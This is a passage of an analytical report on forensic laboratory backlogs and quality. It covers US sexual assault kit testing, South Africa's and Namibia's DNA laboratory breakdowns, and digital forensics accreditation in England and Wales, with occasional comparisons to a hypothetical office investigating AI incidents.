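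Three quarters of the completed investigations did not lead to an indictment. Most often, prosecutors had already taken the case to court without testing the kit. In other cases the suspect had died, the DNA belonged to a consensual partner, the evidence was too weak or the legal deadline for prosecution had passed. A total of 524 laboratory results had arrived too late for an indictment by February 2019, according to IAPE's *Cuyahoga County Sexual Assault Kit Task Force nears indictment* (2019). By then the task force had indicted 719 people and obtained convictions against 404.

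Analysts could still obtain DNA profiles from kits up to two decades old, whereas an AI company may delete its logs after 30 days.

It is hard to tell how many of the indictments depended on DNA. Lovell and Flannery found that 42% of the files already named or partly named a suspect. More than 20% of completed investigations without a database match still led to an indictment, compared with 25% of all completed investigations. Detectives could presumably have pursued some of these cases years earlier without a DNA test, so the results partly reflect the value of reopening neglected files.

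Researchers at Case Western Reserve University estimated that testing and investigating the kits cost $9.6 million and prevented future assaults that would have cost the community $48.3 million, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Looking backwards can tell us a whole lot about moving forward*. The estimated benefit depends on how many more assaults the offenders would have committed, which nobody can observe. The article also reports that the city's regular sex crimes unit had 10 to 14 detectives, although a review had recommended 30. Each detective had 57 to 80 cases a year, far more than the task force's investigators completed.

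Detroit had a similar experience on a larger scale. By November 2022, it had tested all 11,341 rape kits found in a police storage facility in 2009. According to the Wayne County Prosecutor's Office's *All 11,341 Untested Rape Kits Discovered in 2009 Have Been Tested* (2022), prosecutors had closed only about 4,800 of the cases and obtained 239 convictions, and thousands of cases still awaited review. Convictions had reached 260 by about mid-2025, according to the office's *Detroit Man Arrested and Charged in Three Sexual Assaults*.

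Paying only for tests produced especially few early prosecutions. In 2015 the Manhattan district attorney's office awarded nearly $38 million to 32 places around the country, solely to analyze kits. By September 2018 they had sent 62,915 kits to laboratories and obtained 8,185 database matches, but had reported only 196 arrests and 58 convictions. At least 2,785 of the matches confirmed a suspect police had already identified. Arrests and convictions would have risen later, since prosecutions take time.

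The federal Sexual Assault Kit Initiative also pays for investigators, prosecutors and support for victims. When the Justice Department's inspector general reviewed it, the initiative had resulted in 189 convictions and 795 guilty pleas from more than 81,500 tested kits (*DOJ OIG Releases Report*). That is a higher rate than in the Manhattan programme, but the federal cases may have had longer to reach court.

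### Triage and the people it leaves waiting

Triage, or handling the most urgent requests first, can shorten the wait for some requests, but it does not add capacity. The hypothetical team can complete ten requests a week and receives 9.5. If, each time it finishes a request, it next takes any that are waiting from the more urgent half, those take about 0.3 weeks on average and the others about 3.7. The overall average is still two weeks.

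This happened in Texas after the state passed a law requiring laboratories to analyze sexual assault evidence within 90 days. The state's Department of Public Safety met the deadline but fell behind on other kinds of cases, according to its grant application in the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *FY 2024 DNA Capacity Enhancement for Backlog Reduction (CEBR) Program* (2024). Submissions for biological analysis also rose by 13% in two years.

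Oregon went further and, in January 2025, stopped all DNA analysis for property crimes until its state laboratory had cleared its backlog of sexual assault kits, which it hoped to do by about the end of the year. The backlog stayed in the low 500s for most of 2025, according to the Oregon State Police's *Department of State Police Forensic Services Report on Sexual Assault Kits* (2026). The halt may have kept the backlog from growing, but it left burglary victims without DNA analysis for a year.

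Opponents of triage object that it denies some victims a result, and that officials are poor at predicting which results will matter. Laboratories and police have often put assaults by strangers first, reasoning that a test adds little if the victim can name the attacker. Victims know the attacker in roughly three quarters or more of rapes. In Cleveland, kits from stranger and acquaintance assaults produced database matches about equally often, and more than a quarter of the defendants were linked to more than one victim. Forensic Magazine's *5 Lessons Learned from Decades of Sexual Assault Kit Testing* describes a Houston kit from a 1996 rape with a known suspect. When a laboratory finally tested it, the DNA matched evidence from an unsolved 1990 double killing.

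Property crimes can matter for the same reason. Mike Lyttle, who helps run Tennessee's state laboratories, told Stateline that postponing nonviolent cases may mean missing offenders who go on to commit worse crimes.

Defenders of ranking cases reply that a laboratory with too little capacity must make some people wait. If it tested evidence in order of arrival, a murder would wait behind last month's burglaries. This argument does not justify every way of ranking cases, and delaying a test is easier to defend than refusing it. The Cleveland task force gave top priority to investigations with a legal deadline within six months and to serial sex offenders who were free or due for release within five years. Both rules are better than guessing whether a test will be useful, because they rest on facts that investigators can check.

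An AI investigator could likewise start with cases whose logs are about to expire, if only to have the logs preserved. Ranking cases by how serious the harm looks would be less reliable, because a minor complaint may be the first sign of a fault that affects everyone using the same model.

### Outsourcing and redesign

In 2020, 47% of public crime laboratories sent some work to other laboratories. Outsourcing adds capacity quickly, but a public laboratory must review all of a private laboratory's DNA data before entering a profile in the national database. NIJ told GAO that this review was a major bottleneck. If the same overworked analysts do the reviews, outsourcing may only move the queue from testing to review.

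Colorado turned to private laboratories after prosecutors accused Yvonne Woods, a former state DNA scientist, of manipulating results during a career of about 30 years. The scandal and a staff shortage slowed testing, and by June 2025 the state took an average of 570 days to process a sexual assault kit, against a goal of 90. It arranged to send more than 1,000 kits to private laboratories, and legislators approved $3 million for outsourcing and laboratory operations. Outsourcing suits a large, fixed set of old kits like this one, if the state has enough reviewers.

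Redesigning the work can also help. Ohio's state laboratory tested Cleveland's kits for DNA without first screening them for body fluids. In 2020, 44% of the public laboratories that did forensic biology used this approach. It saves time on kits, which are likely to contain biological material, but might waste tests on other evidence.

Connecticut has made the most striking recovery. Its laboratory had its accreditation suspended in 2011 and then faced a backlog of 12,000 cases, with waits of up to two and a half years by 2013. By 2025 its average turnaround was 20 days across all types of evidence and about 27 days for DNA. Its director, Guy Vallaro, credits the staff. The recovery shows that a long queue need not be permanent, but without a comparison laboratory, nobody can separate the staff's contribution from the effects of redesign, management or money.

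### Steady money for a steady flow

Washington State took nearly a decade to test more than 10,000 old sexual assault kits, finishing in January 2025, according to Dailyfly's *Washington report details elimination of sexual assault kit backlog*. Temporary money can pay to clear a fixed backlog like that, but new cases keep arriving, so a laboratory needs permanent staff to prevent the next one.

Tennessee added 50 forensic scientists over four years. Its turnaround time for sexual assault requests fell from a peak of 45 weeks in August 2022 to 17 weeks in January 2025, according to Forensic Magazine's *Report Stresses Need for More Crime Labs as Demand Climbs*. Only some of the other types of testing became faster, so even a large increase in staff did not meet all the demand.

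Federal grants are an uncertain basis for such hiring. In 2024 Congress renewed the Debbie Smith programme and authorised $151 million a year until 2029 (White House, *Bills Signed*, 2024). But an authorisation only sets a ceiling, and Congress provided $120 million in both 2024 and 2025. President Trump's 2026 budget proposed another $120 million, but also a 71% cut to a separate grant that laboratories use for equipment and training.

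In Texas, the 2024 grant of $3.2 million helped the Department of Public Safety keep 14 analysts and technicians. The department said inflation was making equipment and software unaffordable without federal help. *Texas DPS to Receive More Than $2.7M to Reduce DNA Testing Backlog* (2026), from Senator John Cornyn's office, reports that the department received a further $2.8 million in April 2026. That was about $450,000 less than in 2024.

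## South Africa and Namibia: laboratories that were built but not sustained

American laboratories mostly kept working while their queues grew. South Africa is an upper-middle-income country and its police had automated DNA laboratories, but testing there nearly stopped in 2020. The police lost the software that tracked their evidence, and had let contracts for chemicals and maintenance lapse. Six years later they had more than 200,000 overdue samples. The laboratory in neighbouring Namibia is smaller and works steadily, but it finishes fewer cases than it receives. The World Bank moved Namibia down to its lower-middle-income group in 2025.

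### The company that owned the tracking software

A laboratory needs to track its exhibits to prove a chain of custody. From 2010 the South African Police Service (SAPS) did this with Property Control and Exhibit Management (PCEM), a system it licensed from the company Forensic Data Analysts. SAPS's *Forensic Services* (2021), a briefing to Parliament, gives a timeline of how the arrangement broke down.

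In October 2017 the police watchdog recommended that SAPS stop paying the company until detectives finished investigating alleged corruption, fraud and money laundering. The next month Parliament's public accounts committee told SAPS to cancel its contracts with the company and pay it nothing. SAPS stopped paying. In April 2018 the company cut off access to PCEM and two other systems, one of which handled firearm permits. SAPS regained access five days later, but the company went to court for its fees. In January 2019 the court ruled that the company owned the firearm system and barred SAPS from using it.

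SAPS went back to paying monthly licence fees and tried to buy the software outright. In January 2020 it identified a possible replacement for PCEM, but a few days later it promised not to develop one until the parties had settled what the company's software was worth. SAPS therefore had no replacement when PCEM went out of use in June 2020, and laboratory staff tracked exhibits by hand until April 2021.

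The talks ended in August 2020. By then SAPS doubted that it would get what it was paying for, because a third party also claimed rights to PCEM, the software might infringe a patent, and the technical design was not available. In February 2021 the company demanded 644 million rand for the three systems and 120 million rand for maintenance and support, based on what SAPS calls an alleged oral agreement.

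SAPS had good reason to withhold payment in 2017, because Parliament had told it to and the supplier was under investigation for fraud. In March 2021, however, a different committee told it to end the legal dispute and carry out its agreement with the company so that PCEM could run again (Parliament of South Africa, 2021). SAPS's mistake was to depend on the supplier for more than two years after it first withheld payment without preparing another way to track evidence.

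### Chemicals, swabs and service contracts

The laboratories were in trouble about a year before the shutdown, although the software dispute gets much of the blame. SAnews' *SAPS forensic laboratories clearing backlog, says Cele* (2021) reports that Bheki Cele, then police minister, told Parliament that the operating budget for the financial year beginning in April 2019 ran out by July. More money came in November, too late to buy anything before the new year, and meanwhile old contracts expired without replacements. Cele said the laboratories' core work was at a standstill until August 2020. They also ran short of the kits that measure how much DNA a sample contains, which they must do before producing a profile. He blamed this shortage on poor contract management.

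More money did not solve the problem. In March 2021 the parliamentary committee complained that there was no sign of improvement despite an extra R350 million, and that laboratories had lacked chemicals for two months. SAPS put the increase at about R250 million, which took the forensic division's operating budget to R563 million.

SAPS also told Parliament that it had enough analysts and equipment. Its automated line for reference samples, which come from known people, could process 2,880 cases a day. At that rate it could have cleared the 119,887 reference cases then waiting in 42 working days, if no more had arrived. The automated line for crime-scene evidence could process only 167 cases a day, and a manual process could handle another 448. But neither automated line had a maintenance contract, and shortages of inexpensive supplies such as protective clothing and swabs were holding up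 the use of expensive equipment.

Members of the Western Cape's provincial parliament saw the effects when they visited the Cape Town laboratory in June 2021. Most of the equipment in its biology section had stopped working since the contract for its robotic system expired, according to the parliament's *Report of the Standing Committee on Community Safety, Cultural Affairs and Sport*. Staff said that one broken instrument could hold up the whole process and that only two companies in the country could do the work. The section finished 77% of the cases it registered in the 2019/20 financial year, but 17% in April and May 2021.

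### Three repairs

In May 2021 Cele promised to return the laboratories to normal within 18 months. The police had set apart a fixed backlog of 210,864 cases, and by 19 August they had cut it to 166,327. SAPS's *Progress made in dealing with and the elimination of the DNA Analysis* (2021) also shows that 114,962 new cases had arrived since April, of which the laboratories had finished 43,658. Counting old and new cases together, the laboratories completed 77% as many as they received, and the total waiting rose to about 238,000. Setting old cases apart is a sensible way to make sure somebody works on them, but progress on that list doesn't show whether the laboratory is keeping up with the cases it receives.

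The new tracking system was the most successful repair. The State Information Technology Agency, which buys and builds software for the government, added a tracking module to the laboratories' existing administration system. Work began in December 2020, the module went live on 6 April 2021, and the first phase cost just under R3 million. Staff could use the module to search about ten million existing records, and they registered 63,576 cases in its first month. The company's R644 million was for three systems, so the prices are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough that SAPS would probably have done better to build its own much earlier.

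SAPS also began to buy each kind of supply under a separate contract, so that one failed contract would not interrupt all supplies. By August 2021 it had 14 active contracts, eight of them directly for DNA work, and was evaluating bids for six more. It aimed to have both supplies and working machines available 90% of the time. But a DNA test needs all of its supplies at once. If it needed eight, each available 90% of the time and each failing independently of the others, all eight would be available only 43% of the time (0.9 to the power of eight). Keeping supplies in reserve would raise that figure. Splitting the contracts reduced dependence on any one supplier, but it also created many more renewal dates for a purchasing office that had already missed several.

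Manyane reported in *Criminal cases at risk due to DNA backlog crisis* that service contracts had expired again by March 2025. Some machines had been out of order since 2020, and staff were taking parts from one microscope to repair others. The storerooms were so full that exhibits were falling off the shelves, and people wore helmets to go in.

The third repair was to use university laboratories. In August 2021 police officials visited laboratories at the University of KwaZulu-Natal and Stellenbosch University and planned to begin sending work out on 1 October. The universities had instruments, and a partner was to supply the chemicals. SAPS still had to settle the funding and ensure that the chain of custody would hold outside its own buildings. Nearly five years later, Cameron (2026), in *DA calls for emergency expansion of DNA testing capacity*, was still urging the police to form such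 partnerships. Ian Cameron chairs Parliament's police committee and is also a spokesperson for the Democratic Alliance, a political party. His statements are therefore partly campaigning, but their figures come from official replies and presentations.

SAPS took over a new laboratory in KwaZulu-Natal in April 2026, but it was not yet operating at the time (Parliament of South Africa, 2026). The number of technicians across SAPS laboratories had already fallen from 1,810 in 2021 to 1,694 in September 2025, according to The Citizen's *Police labs processed 41% of forensic sample backlog in six-month period*, even though SAPS had planned to recruit 150 analysts in 2021.

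### Cases, exhibits and overdue entries

South African officials and journalists use the word "backlog" for several quantities. A case may include many exhibits, so a count of cases differs from a count of exhibits. Some figures cover everything waiting in the laboratories, and others only what has passed a time limit. The best recent source is the police minister's written reply in the National Assembly's *Question 3717* (2026). Two of the other figures come from the National Forensic Oversight and Ethics Board (the DNA Board), as cited in Cassim's *A Submission on the Privatisation of DNA Forensic Processing* (2026) and Cameron's *DA seeks SAPS answers about DNA delays denying survivors justice* (2026).

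| Date | Number | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | 117,738 | Cases waiting | Police minister, quoted by Manyane |
| March 2021 | 172,787 | Waiting; "cases" in the press, "case exhibits" in Parliament's statement | Head of the laboratories, quoted by Manyane |
| 10 March 2021 | 228,229 | Cases waiting for DNA analysis | SAPS |
| 19 August 2021 | About 238,000 | Cases waiting, old and new | SAPS |
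| December 2024 | 141,190 | Overdue; probably exhibits | DNA Board, quoted by Cassim |
| March 2025 | About 175,500 | Overdue DNA entries | DNA Board, quoted by Cameron |
| June 2026 | 228,017 | Overdue exhibit entries | National Assembly |

The two figures for March 2021 differ by about 55,000, and SAPS did not explain why. The "140,000 cases" that newspapers reported in March 2025 were most likely the DNA Board's figure of 141,190 from December 2024. That figure may count exhibits rather than cases. Cassim calls them cases, but he also uses that word for the year's 502,407 registrations, which were exhibits according to the board's presentation, as quoted by Cameron.

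The table's backlog figures for March 2021 and June 2026 match only by coincidence, because the first counts cases waiting and the second counts exhibits past their time limit. The laboratories had 298,710 DNA entries on hand altogether in June 2026. The last three rows are a better guide to the trend. If they all use the same time limits, overdue work grew by about 4,800 entries a month.

Demand explains part of this. According to Cassim, registrations rose by nearly a third from 2023/24, when there were 383,614, to 2024/25. The laboratories were again working at a substantial rate, finishing 358,684 exhibits in 2024/25, but they would have needed to finish far more to keep up.

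The total of 228,017 also overstates how badly the courts were affected. About 85% of the overdue entries were reference samples, which the minister described as intelligence-related and not required for court. The other 33,678 came from crime scenes, and SAPS had already assigned two thirds of those to analysts. The delayed reference samples still matter, because police cannot match a crime to a known offender whose profile is not yet in the database. The minister's assurance that reports for court faced no delays is also hard to believe. The same reply gives the average age of entries on hand as about 800 days, and according to a report described by Manyane, prosecutors had withdrawn criminal cases because of the backlog.

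### The 2026 audit and the President's deadline

In October 2026 the DNA Board told Parliament that the laboratories had finished only 1.5% of the DNA profiles generated in 2025/26 within the prescribed 30 days (Cruywagen, 2026, *Only 1.5% of SAPS DNA samples are processed within target time*). SAPS reports better results because it uses a different target, and the choice of target matters a great deal. In the previous year, according to the board, the laboratories finished 3.5% of mouth swabs from known people within 30 days, 9% of routine case exhibits within 35 days, and 36% of non-routine ones within 113 days. They missed every target by a wide margin, but most of the work was late rather than abandoned, since they finished 71% of the exhibits registered that year.

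The Auditor-General, who audits public bodies for Parliament, found problems in both detective work and the forensic services. *800 dockets for one detective, undermined forensic services* (Dolley, 2026) reports that some detectives were handling 600 to 800 cases each and that some of the forensic services' computers did not work. The auditors nevertheless accepted the police's financial statements for the sixth year running, and the police had spent their entire budget. The auditors' serious findings about the police's performance figures rose from 14 to 19, according to Parliament of South Africa's *Select Committee on Security and Justice Concerned About AG Audit Findings*. The police often could not produce evidence for the results they claimed. A finance ministry or foreign donor that looked only at the accounts would have missed these problems.

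On 29 September 2026 President Cyril Ramaphosa gave the police and forensic authorities 60 days to present "a funded plan to reduce forensic backlogs" with clear turnaround standards for priority cases of violence against women. He also ordered them to reserve capacity for urgent samples in cases of rape or murder of women and children, according to eNCA's *From broken streetlights to stalled cases* (2026). The second order may achieve less than intended, because giving priority to two thirds of the queue cannot speed it up much without more capacity. In June such offences, together with other gender-based violence, accounted for 32,009 of the 47,283 crime-scene entries on hand.

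In November the acting police minister did not tell Parliament how many exhibits were still awaiting analysis in 12 murder cases in Ekurhuleni, near Johannesburg. The minister replied that the number was "not readily available" and mentioned risks to the investigations, according to a statement by Cameron in allAfrica's *Minister Fails to Confirm Completion of DNA Analysis in Ekurhuleni Murder Cases* (2026). Cameron asked whether SAPS was withholding the number or did not know it. If SAPS did not know, the tracking system was failing at one of the main tasks the state had built it to do.

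The 60 days ended on 28 November. According to SAnews' *Accountability in action* (2026), Ramaphosa told Parliament four days earlier that he had directed officials to develop the plan, but he did not say it was finished or announce a budget. He promised public progress reports every quarter. If those reports gave arrivals and completions separately, and counted exhibits the same way each time, outsiders could at last tell whether the laboratories were catching up.

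### Namibia's arithmetic

Namibia once sent samples to Canada and South Africa, but its police now do all DNA analysis for criminal cases at their own institute in the capital, Windhoek. In June 2026 Nelius Becker, the head of police forensics, said the institute had a backlog of 7,000 DNA cases, received about 1,000 new ones a quarter and completed "above 70%" of that number. allAfrica's *Namibian Police Need N$30m to Clear DNA Backlog* (2026) also reports, citing Becker, that the DNA division had an operating budget of around N$3.5 million (Namibian dollars, each worth one rand) and needed more than N$30 million to clear the backlog.

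If the laboratory completes exactly 70% of what it receives, the backlog grows by 300 cases a quarter, or 1,200 a year. It would reach 8,200 by mid-2027 and double in just under six years. Growth may be slower, since Becker said "above" 70%. Past figures also suggest slower growth, because the institute reported a backlog of over 4,300 samples in 2021, and a rise to 7,000 in five years is about 540 a year. However, the earlier figure is in samples and the later one in cases, and a case may contain several samples, so the backlog may have grown faster than that.

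Suppose the government paid N$30 million once and it cleared all 7,000 cases. With the same budget as before, the backlog would return:

| Share of new cases completed | Growth per year | Time until 7,000 cases are waiting again |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,200 | Under 6 years |
| 80% | 800 | Nearly 9 years |
| 90% | 400 | 17½ years |

A single payment would therefore help for several years but would not end the problem. At the 70% rate, the laboratory would have to complete another 1,200 cases every year to stop the queue from growing. The N$30 million is about N$4,300 per waiting case, whereas the present budget is only N$1,250 per completed case, perhaps because it leaves out salaries or new equipment. At those two rates, the extra cases would cost between N$1.5 million and N$5.1 million a year. Even the higher sum is much smaller than N$30 million, but paying it every year would more than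 double the division's operating budget.

The article also describes N$30 million as an annual cost. That seems less likely, because N$30 million would pay for about 7,000 cases a year at N$4,300 each, and only 4,000 arrive.

A one-off payment could do more if part of it bought new instruments. Becker said many of the laboratory's instruments were near the end of their lives. New ones might let the same analysts complete more than 1,000 cases a quarter, and the backlog would then shrink for as long as the government paid for chemicals and servicing. If the old instruments fail before anyone replaces them, the 70% will fall too. The police are also considering laboratories in other regions, so that evidence would not have to travel as far. Each would need its own instruments, staff and supplies, and the existing laboratory already lacks money for these.

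### Why the laboratories fell behind

Namibia's main problem appears to be money. Its laboratory has a steady output, but its budget is too small for the work it receives. South Africa more often could not turn the money it had into supplies. Its laboratories received large budget increases in 2020 and 2021 and still ran out of chemicals, because officials had not written specifications, compared bids and renewed contracts in time. A reliable yearly grant from a donor could help Namibia, but it might have done little for South Africa in 2021 without people who knew how to buy laboratory supplies.

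Cassim proposes contracting DNA tests out to accredited private laboratories, aiming to halve turnaround times within three years. Private laboratories may well be faster, and South Africa has tried for years to fix its own. But the police would have to write, monitor and renew the contracts, and a lack of skill in managing contracts helped to cause the backlog. The police would also depend on another supplier whose departure could stop the work.

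Depending on a supplier is sometimes reasonable. A poorer country cannot make its own DNA instruments, and the free American software that Brazil uses has served it well. South Africa ran into trouble because it used a system that it did not own and could not replace quickly. It could have reduced that risk by securing a contractual right to keep using the software during a dispute, or by having a simple substitute ready. The module that eventually replaced PCEM took less than four months to build.

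An office that investigates AI incidents would need no swabs or chemicals, and its computers would be easier to replace than a DNA laboratory's robots. It would probably spend more of its running budget on software licences and fees for hosted AI models. If a subscription lapsed, the office would have nothing in reserve, whereas a laboratory whose chemical contract expires can still use the supplies in its storeroom.

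## Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025: digital forensics in England and Wales

A forensic laboratory has to convince a court that its results are right, usually by showing that it is accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. In England and Wales, regulators extended the accreditation requirement from DNA and drugs to the phones and computers that police seize. Digital forensics is probably the discipline closest to AI investigation, because examiners depend on software that other people keep changing.

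### What the standard demands

The current edition of the standard dates from 2017. Assessors check a laboratory against each of its eight clauses, according to the Scottish Police Authority's *Digital Forensics* (2025). For a police unit that extracts messages from phones, the main requirements come to roughly this:

1. The unit identifies anything that could bias its results and shows how it limits the risk. Its examiners may work for the same force as the detectives who want the messages.
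2. It decides what skills each task needs, tests its staff on them, authorises people for particular tasks and keeps checking that they remain competent.
3. It validates each method before relying on it, for instance by running it on phones whose contents it already knows.
4. It works out how uncertain its measurements are. If a result is not a number, the unit should still know the main ways in which the method can go wrong.
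5. It keeps records that would let another expert repeat the work, including who did what and with which version of a tool.
6. It takes proficiency tests, or compares its results with those of other laboratories.
7. When work goes wrong, it finds the cause, corrects the affected results and checks that the remedy worked.
8. An outside accreditation body reads its documents, watches its staff at work, lists the failings it must correct, and comes back regularly after granting accreditation.

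Validation can only put an upper limit on a method's error rate. Suppose the unit tries a method on 100 phones and finds no mistakes. A method that failed on 3% of phones would still pass all 100 tests about one time in 20 (0.97 to the power of 100). The unit could therefore say with reasonable confidence that the error rate is below about 3%, but only for phones like the ones it tested.

Uncertainty matters most when a result is near a legal limit. To estimate a car's speed from CCTV, an examiner measures how far the car moved between two frames and divides by the time between them. A car that covers 10 metres in half a second is doing 72 km/h. But if the distance could be off by half a metre and the time by a fiftieth of a second, the true speed could be between about 66 and 79 km/h, so the estimate can't show whether the driver broke a 70 km/h limit.

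Police in England and Wales have had trouble with this kind of estimate. The Forensic Science Regulator, who sets quality rules for forensic work there, issued a detailed warning about it in August 2024, and the investigation was still running a year later, according to the Regulator's *Annual Report 25 July 2024* (2026). Gary Pugh, who held the post until July 2025, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that fifteen police organisations immediately stopped doing the work after an earlier letter about the risks (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025).

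Accreditation covers only named methods. NIST's *Certificate of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2026) for iBeta, a testing company in Colorado, covers only biometrics testing. The accreditation is for competence "for a defined scope", with the services listed separately. Similarly, a police unit might be accredited to copy a phone but not to interpret the location data on it. Even for a listed method, the certificate means that assessors found the laboratory able to do the work properly, not that they checked the result in any particular defendant's case.

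### The deadline of October 2017

The government closed England and Wales's state-owned Forensic Science Service in March 2012 because it was losing about £2 million a month. Police forces then bought tests from private companies or did more work themselves. They already examined many phones and computers in their own units, few of which were accredited.

In December 2011 Andrew Rennison, then the regulator, announced that all digital forensic work would need ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation by 2015. Units said they could not be ready in time, and in August 2014 the deadline for most digital work moved to October 2017. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national body that assesses laboratories, gives this history in its *Review of digital forensic laboratory applications for accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025*.

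Many police forces also missed the October 2017 deadline, according to the Forensic Science Regulator's *Annual Report 2017*, although a parliamentary committee had insisted the year before that they must meet it. The report does not say how many did. England and Wales have 43 territorial police forces, and between 2015 and August 2018 UKAS accredited about 30 organisations for digital work, possibly including private companies.

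UKAS reviewed 61 first assessments from those years. A mandatory finding is a failing that the unit must correct before UKAS will accredit it.

| | Computers | Phones | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessments | 36 | 20 | 5 |
| Average mandatory findings | 50 | 47 | 44 |
| Assessments ending in no offer or a narrower scope | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Assessments needing an extra visit | 53% | 55% | 100% |
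| Average months from application to accreditation | 20 | 14 | 21 |

Some of the findings were about paperwork, but others could have affected a trial. One unit had validated none of the methods listed in its application for accreditation. Examiners at another did not know whether anyone had validated their phone tools. Someone tested a laptop after copying it, in a way that could have altered the evidence. Elsewhere, trainees who had not been passed as competent issued statements, and examiners kept notes in ordinary documents that anyone with access to the folder could change without leaving a trace. Quality checks often covered only the notes, so they would not have revealed it if an examiner had missed half the messages on a phone.

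Most units based their claims of reliability on their staff's training and experience and on commercial tools for which they had no validation data. UKAS concluded that without accreditation they would not have enough objective evidence that their results were right. UKAS depends on the fees that laboratories pay for accreditation, so it is not a neutral judge of the scheme's value. But its examples are specific, and several units discovered that some of their staff were not competent only after they began the regular checks that the standard requires.

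### What accreditation cost

Accreditation took 19 months on average, ranging from nine to 26. UKAS compared two applications of similar size and found that the less prepared unit needed about ten more days of assessors' time, which added roughly £8,700 to its bill. That figure excludes the basic fee and the unit's own work, which was probably the larger expense.

Practitioners resented that work. Forensic Focus' *Lessons Learned In Digital Forensics Standardization* quotes a survey in which one of them wrote, "This money could have been spent on training." Another complained that there was no central body to ask for help and that everyone seemed to be working alone. The regulator's 2017 report largely supports them, describing quality managers and examiners who were trying to meet the deadline alongside their day jobs, without enough investment from their forces.

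Pugh later counted 59 organisations that were each validating methods and writing competency rules independently. If each spent 100 staff days validating the same phone tool, they would use 5,900 days in total. If one laboratory did the full validation and the other 58 each spent ten days checking that the method worked on their own equipment, the total would be 680 days. The standard did not require this duplication, which came largely from the way the country organises its police.

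### The statutory code of 2023

When the 2017 deadline passed, the regulator had no legal power to enforce it. Parliament granted enforcement powers in the Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021, and a statutory code of practice came into force in October 2023. The code defined 51 forensic activities and applied to 34 of them. Most of the digital activities need accreditation.

The code is enforced mainly through the courts. Experts must declare in each report whether their work complied with the code and, if it did not, explain how they controlled the risk. The defence can use a failure to comply to challenge the evidence. In December 2025 Pugh told the Lords committee that there had been relatively few challenges so far, partly because of court delays and partly because lawyers were not yet used to the rules. The regulator can also investigate, demand information and order a laboratory to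 stop work that puts cases at substantial risk.

When Pugh took office in 2021, nobody had a list of the organisations doing forensic work, so he surveyed them. The table gives the estimated share of cases handled in compliance with the code:

| Activity | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DNA analysis | Over 90% | 99.99% |
| Capturing and analyzing data from digital storage devices | 19% | 33% |
| Recovering CCTV footage | 22% | 59% |
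| Specialist video work | 2% | 19% |
| Examining crime scenes | 43% | 40% |

In 2023, six years after the deadline, four fifths of the work on digital devices still did not comply. By 2025 this had fallen to about two thirds. Some of the improvement came from a change of method. In 2023 the regulator judged each digital activity by one of its parts, while the 2025 survey covered all of them. An interim survey found that 37% of work on storage devices complied in 2024, so compliance may have stopped rising. Only 80 of the 136 organisations on the survey platform replied in 2025.

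Work that does not comply with the rules can still be correct. Among the units that examined storage devices, 58% said they had validated their methods and 71% said they had competent practitioners. Both figures were higher in 2023, but the later surveys reached officers outside the main digital units, who had often ignored the rules. A first survey of AI incident investigators would probably overstate compliance too, because it would miss people working outside the main units.

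CCTV recovery improved fastest, and it is the only digital activity in the table for which the code accepts an alternative to accreditation. Officers can instead follow a national police framework, and almost 115,000 police personnel had taken its basic course by July 2025. This alternative suits a simple task that thousands of people do. By contrast, no organisation held accreditation for specialist video analysis, which includes much of the difficult interpretation.

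### Whether validation can keep up with software

Critics argue that software changes too often for the standard to suit digital forensics. A practitioner named Davies told Forensic Focus that it "was never designed in mind with it being applied to digital forensics". A chemist can use the same instrument for years, but a phone's operating system gets a major new version every year, and apps change more often. An update may move or encrypt the messages an examiner wants. The company that sells the extraction tool then updates it too, and the unit's validation no longer covers the version it is using. If an application for accreditation takes 19 months, at least one major version of the phone's operating system will come out before it is finished. The unit then has to choose between an old method that cannot read the phone and a new one that nobody has validated.

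The regulator says urgent work does not have to wait for accreditation. Under the 2017 codes, a laboratory could use a new method before accreditation, provided the customer understood beforehand how far it had been validated. The statutory code keeps a similar route for new or rarely used methods that fall outside a laboratory's accreditation. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Declarations of compliance and non-compliance with the code of practice* supplies wording for these cases, and the expert must attach an explanation of how they controlled the risks. This was always meant as an exception, and a unit that used it for every phone would have no accredited method left.

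A digital forensics unit has to validate its whole method, which includes both the tool and how staff use it. It can keep a few test phones with known contents, rerun the tool on them after each update, and do a full validation only if the results change. UKAS found that most units had no such routine, and that some validated the tool without testing how their own staff used it. Testing after each update matters because a new version could skip deleted messages without warning, and an examiner who had not rerun the test would then report that there were none.

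The critics have a better case about the amount of effort required. In February 2026 members of the regulator's advisory group said that units sometimes spent more on validation than the risk justified, according to the minutes of the Forensic Science Regulator's *Digital Forensics Specialist Group (DFSG) meeting* (2026). The second version of the code, in force since October 2025, makes it easier to adopt another organisation's validation, and members wanted clearer guidance on doing so. They also worried that companies were offering police large amounts of new technology without enough testing, and discussed AI tools that review the contents of seized devices. Marc Bailey, the new regulator, asked whether automatic transcription was reliable enough for witness statements.

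In Scotland, which has a separate legal system, an October 2025 paper from the Scottish Police Authority mentions consultation on pausing ISO/IEC 17025 for digital forensics and adopting a three-tier approach instead.

The problem would be harder for an AI investigator. A phone examiner decides when to install a tool's update and can keep the old version for comparison, but the provider of a hosted AI model can change it without notice, so the investigator may not know to test again.

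### A queue of 20,000 devices

The Lords committee returned to the subject in February 2026 and reported that more than 20,000 digital devices were waiting for analysis, a backlog that had not shrunk in years, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords committee concerned over digital forensics backlog*. The committee also warned that deepfakes would make digital evidence less reliable, and doubted that the police were equipped to use AI well. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, told it that the government did not know how much forces spent on forensics or how many delays there were.

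Accreditation does not directly shorten queues and may lengthen them for a while, because validating tools takes staff time that could be spent examining phones. To address this, the committee wanted more of the work to be shared. The government already planned a National Police Service to bring together functions now spread over 43 forces, and the committee wanted the service's forensic branch to supply everyone with approved software and procedures. In January the Home Secretary had announced £115 million for AI and facial recognition in policing, and the committee asked how much of it would go to forensics. The barrister James Miller called the government's reply "lacklustre" in *Rebuilding Forensic Science for Criminal Justice* (Miller, 2026).

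### Errors in accredited laboratories

The largest quality failure Pugh dealt with as regulator was at a company that tested drivers' blood for drugs. His investigation led the authorities to rescind 1,700 prosecutions. On the face of it, the company had complied with the code and was fully accredited. Pugh told the Lords that accreditation matters but cannot remove every risk in forensic work.

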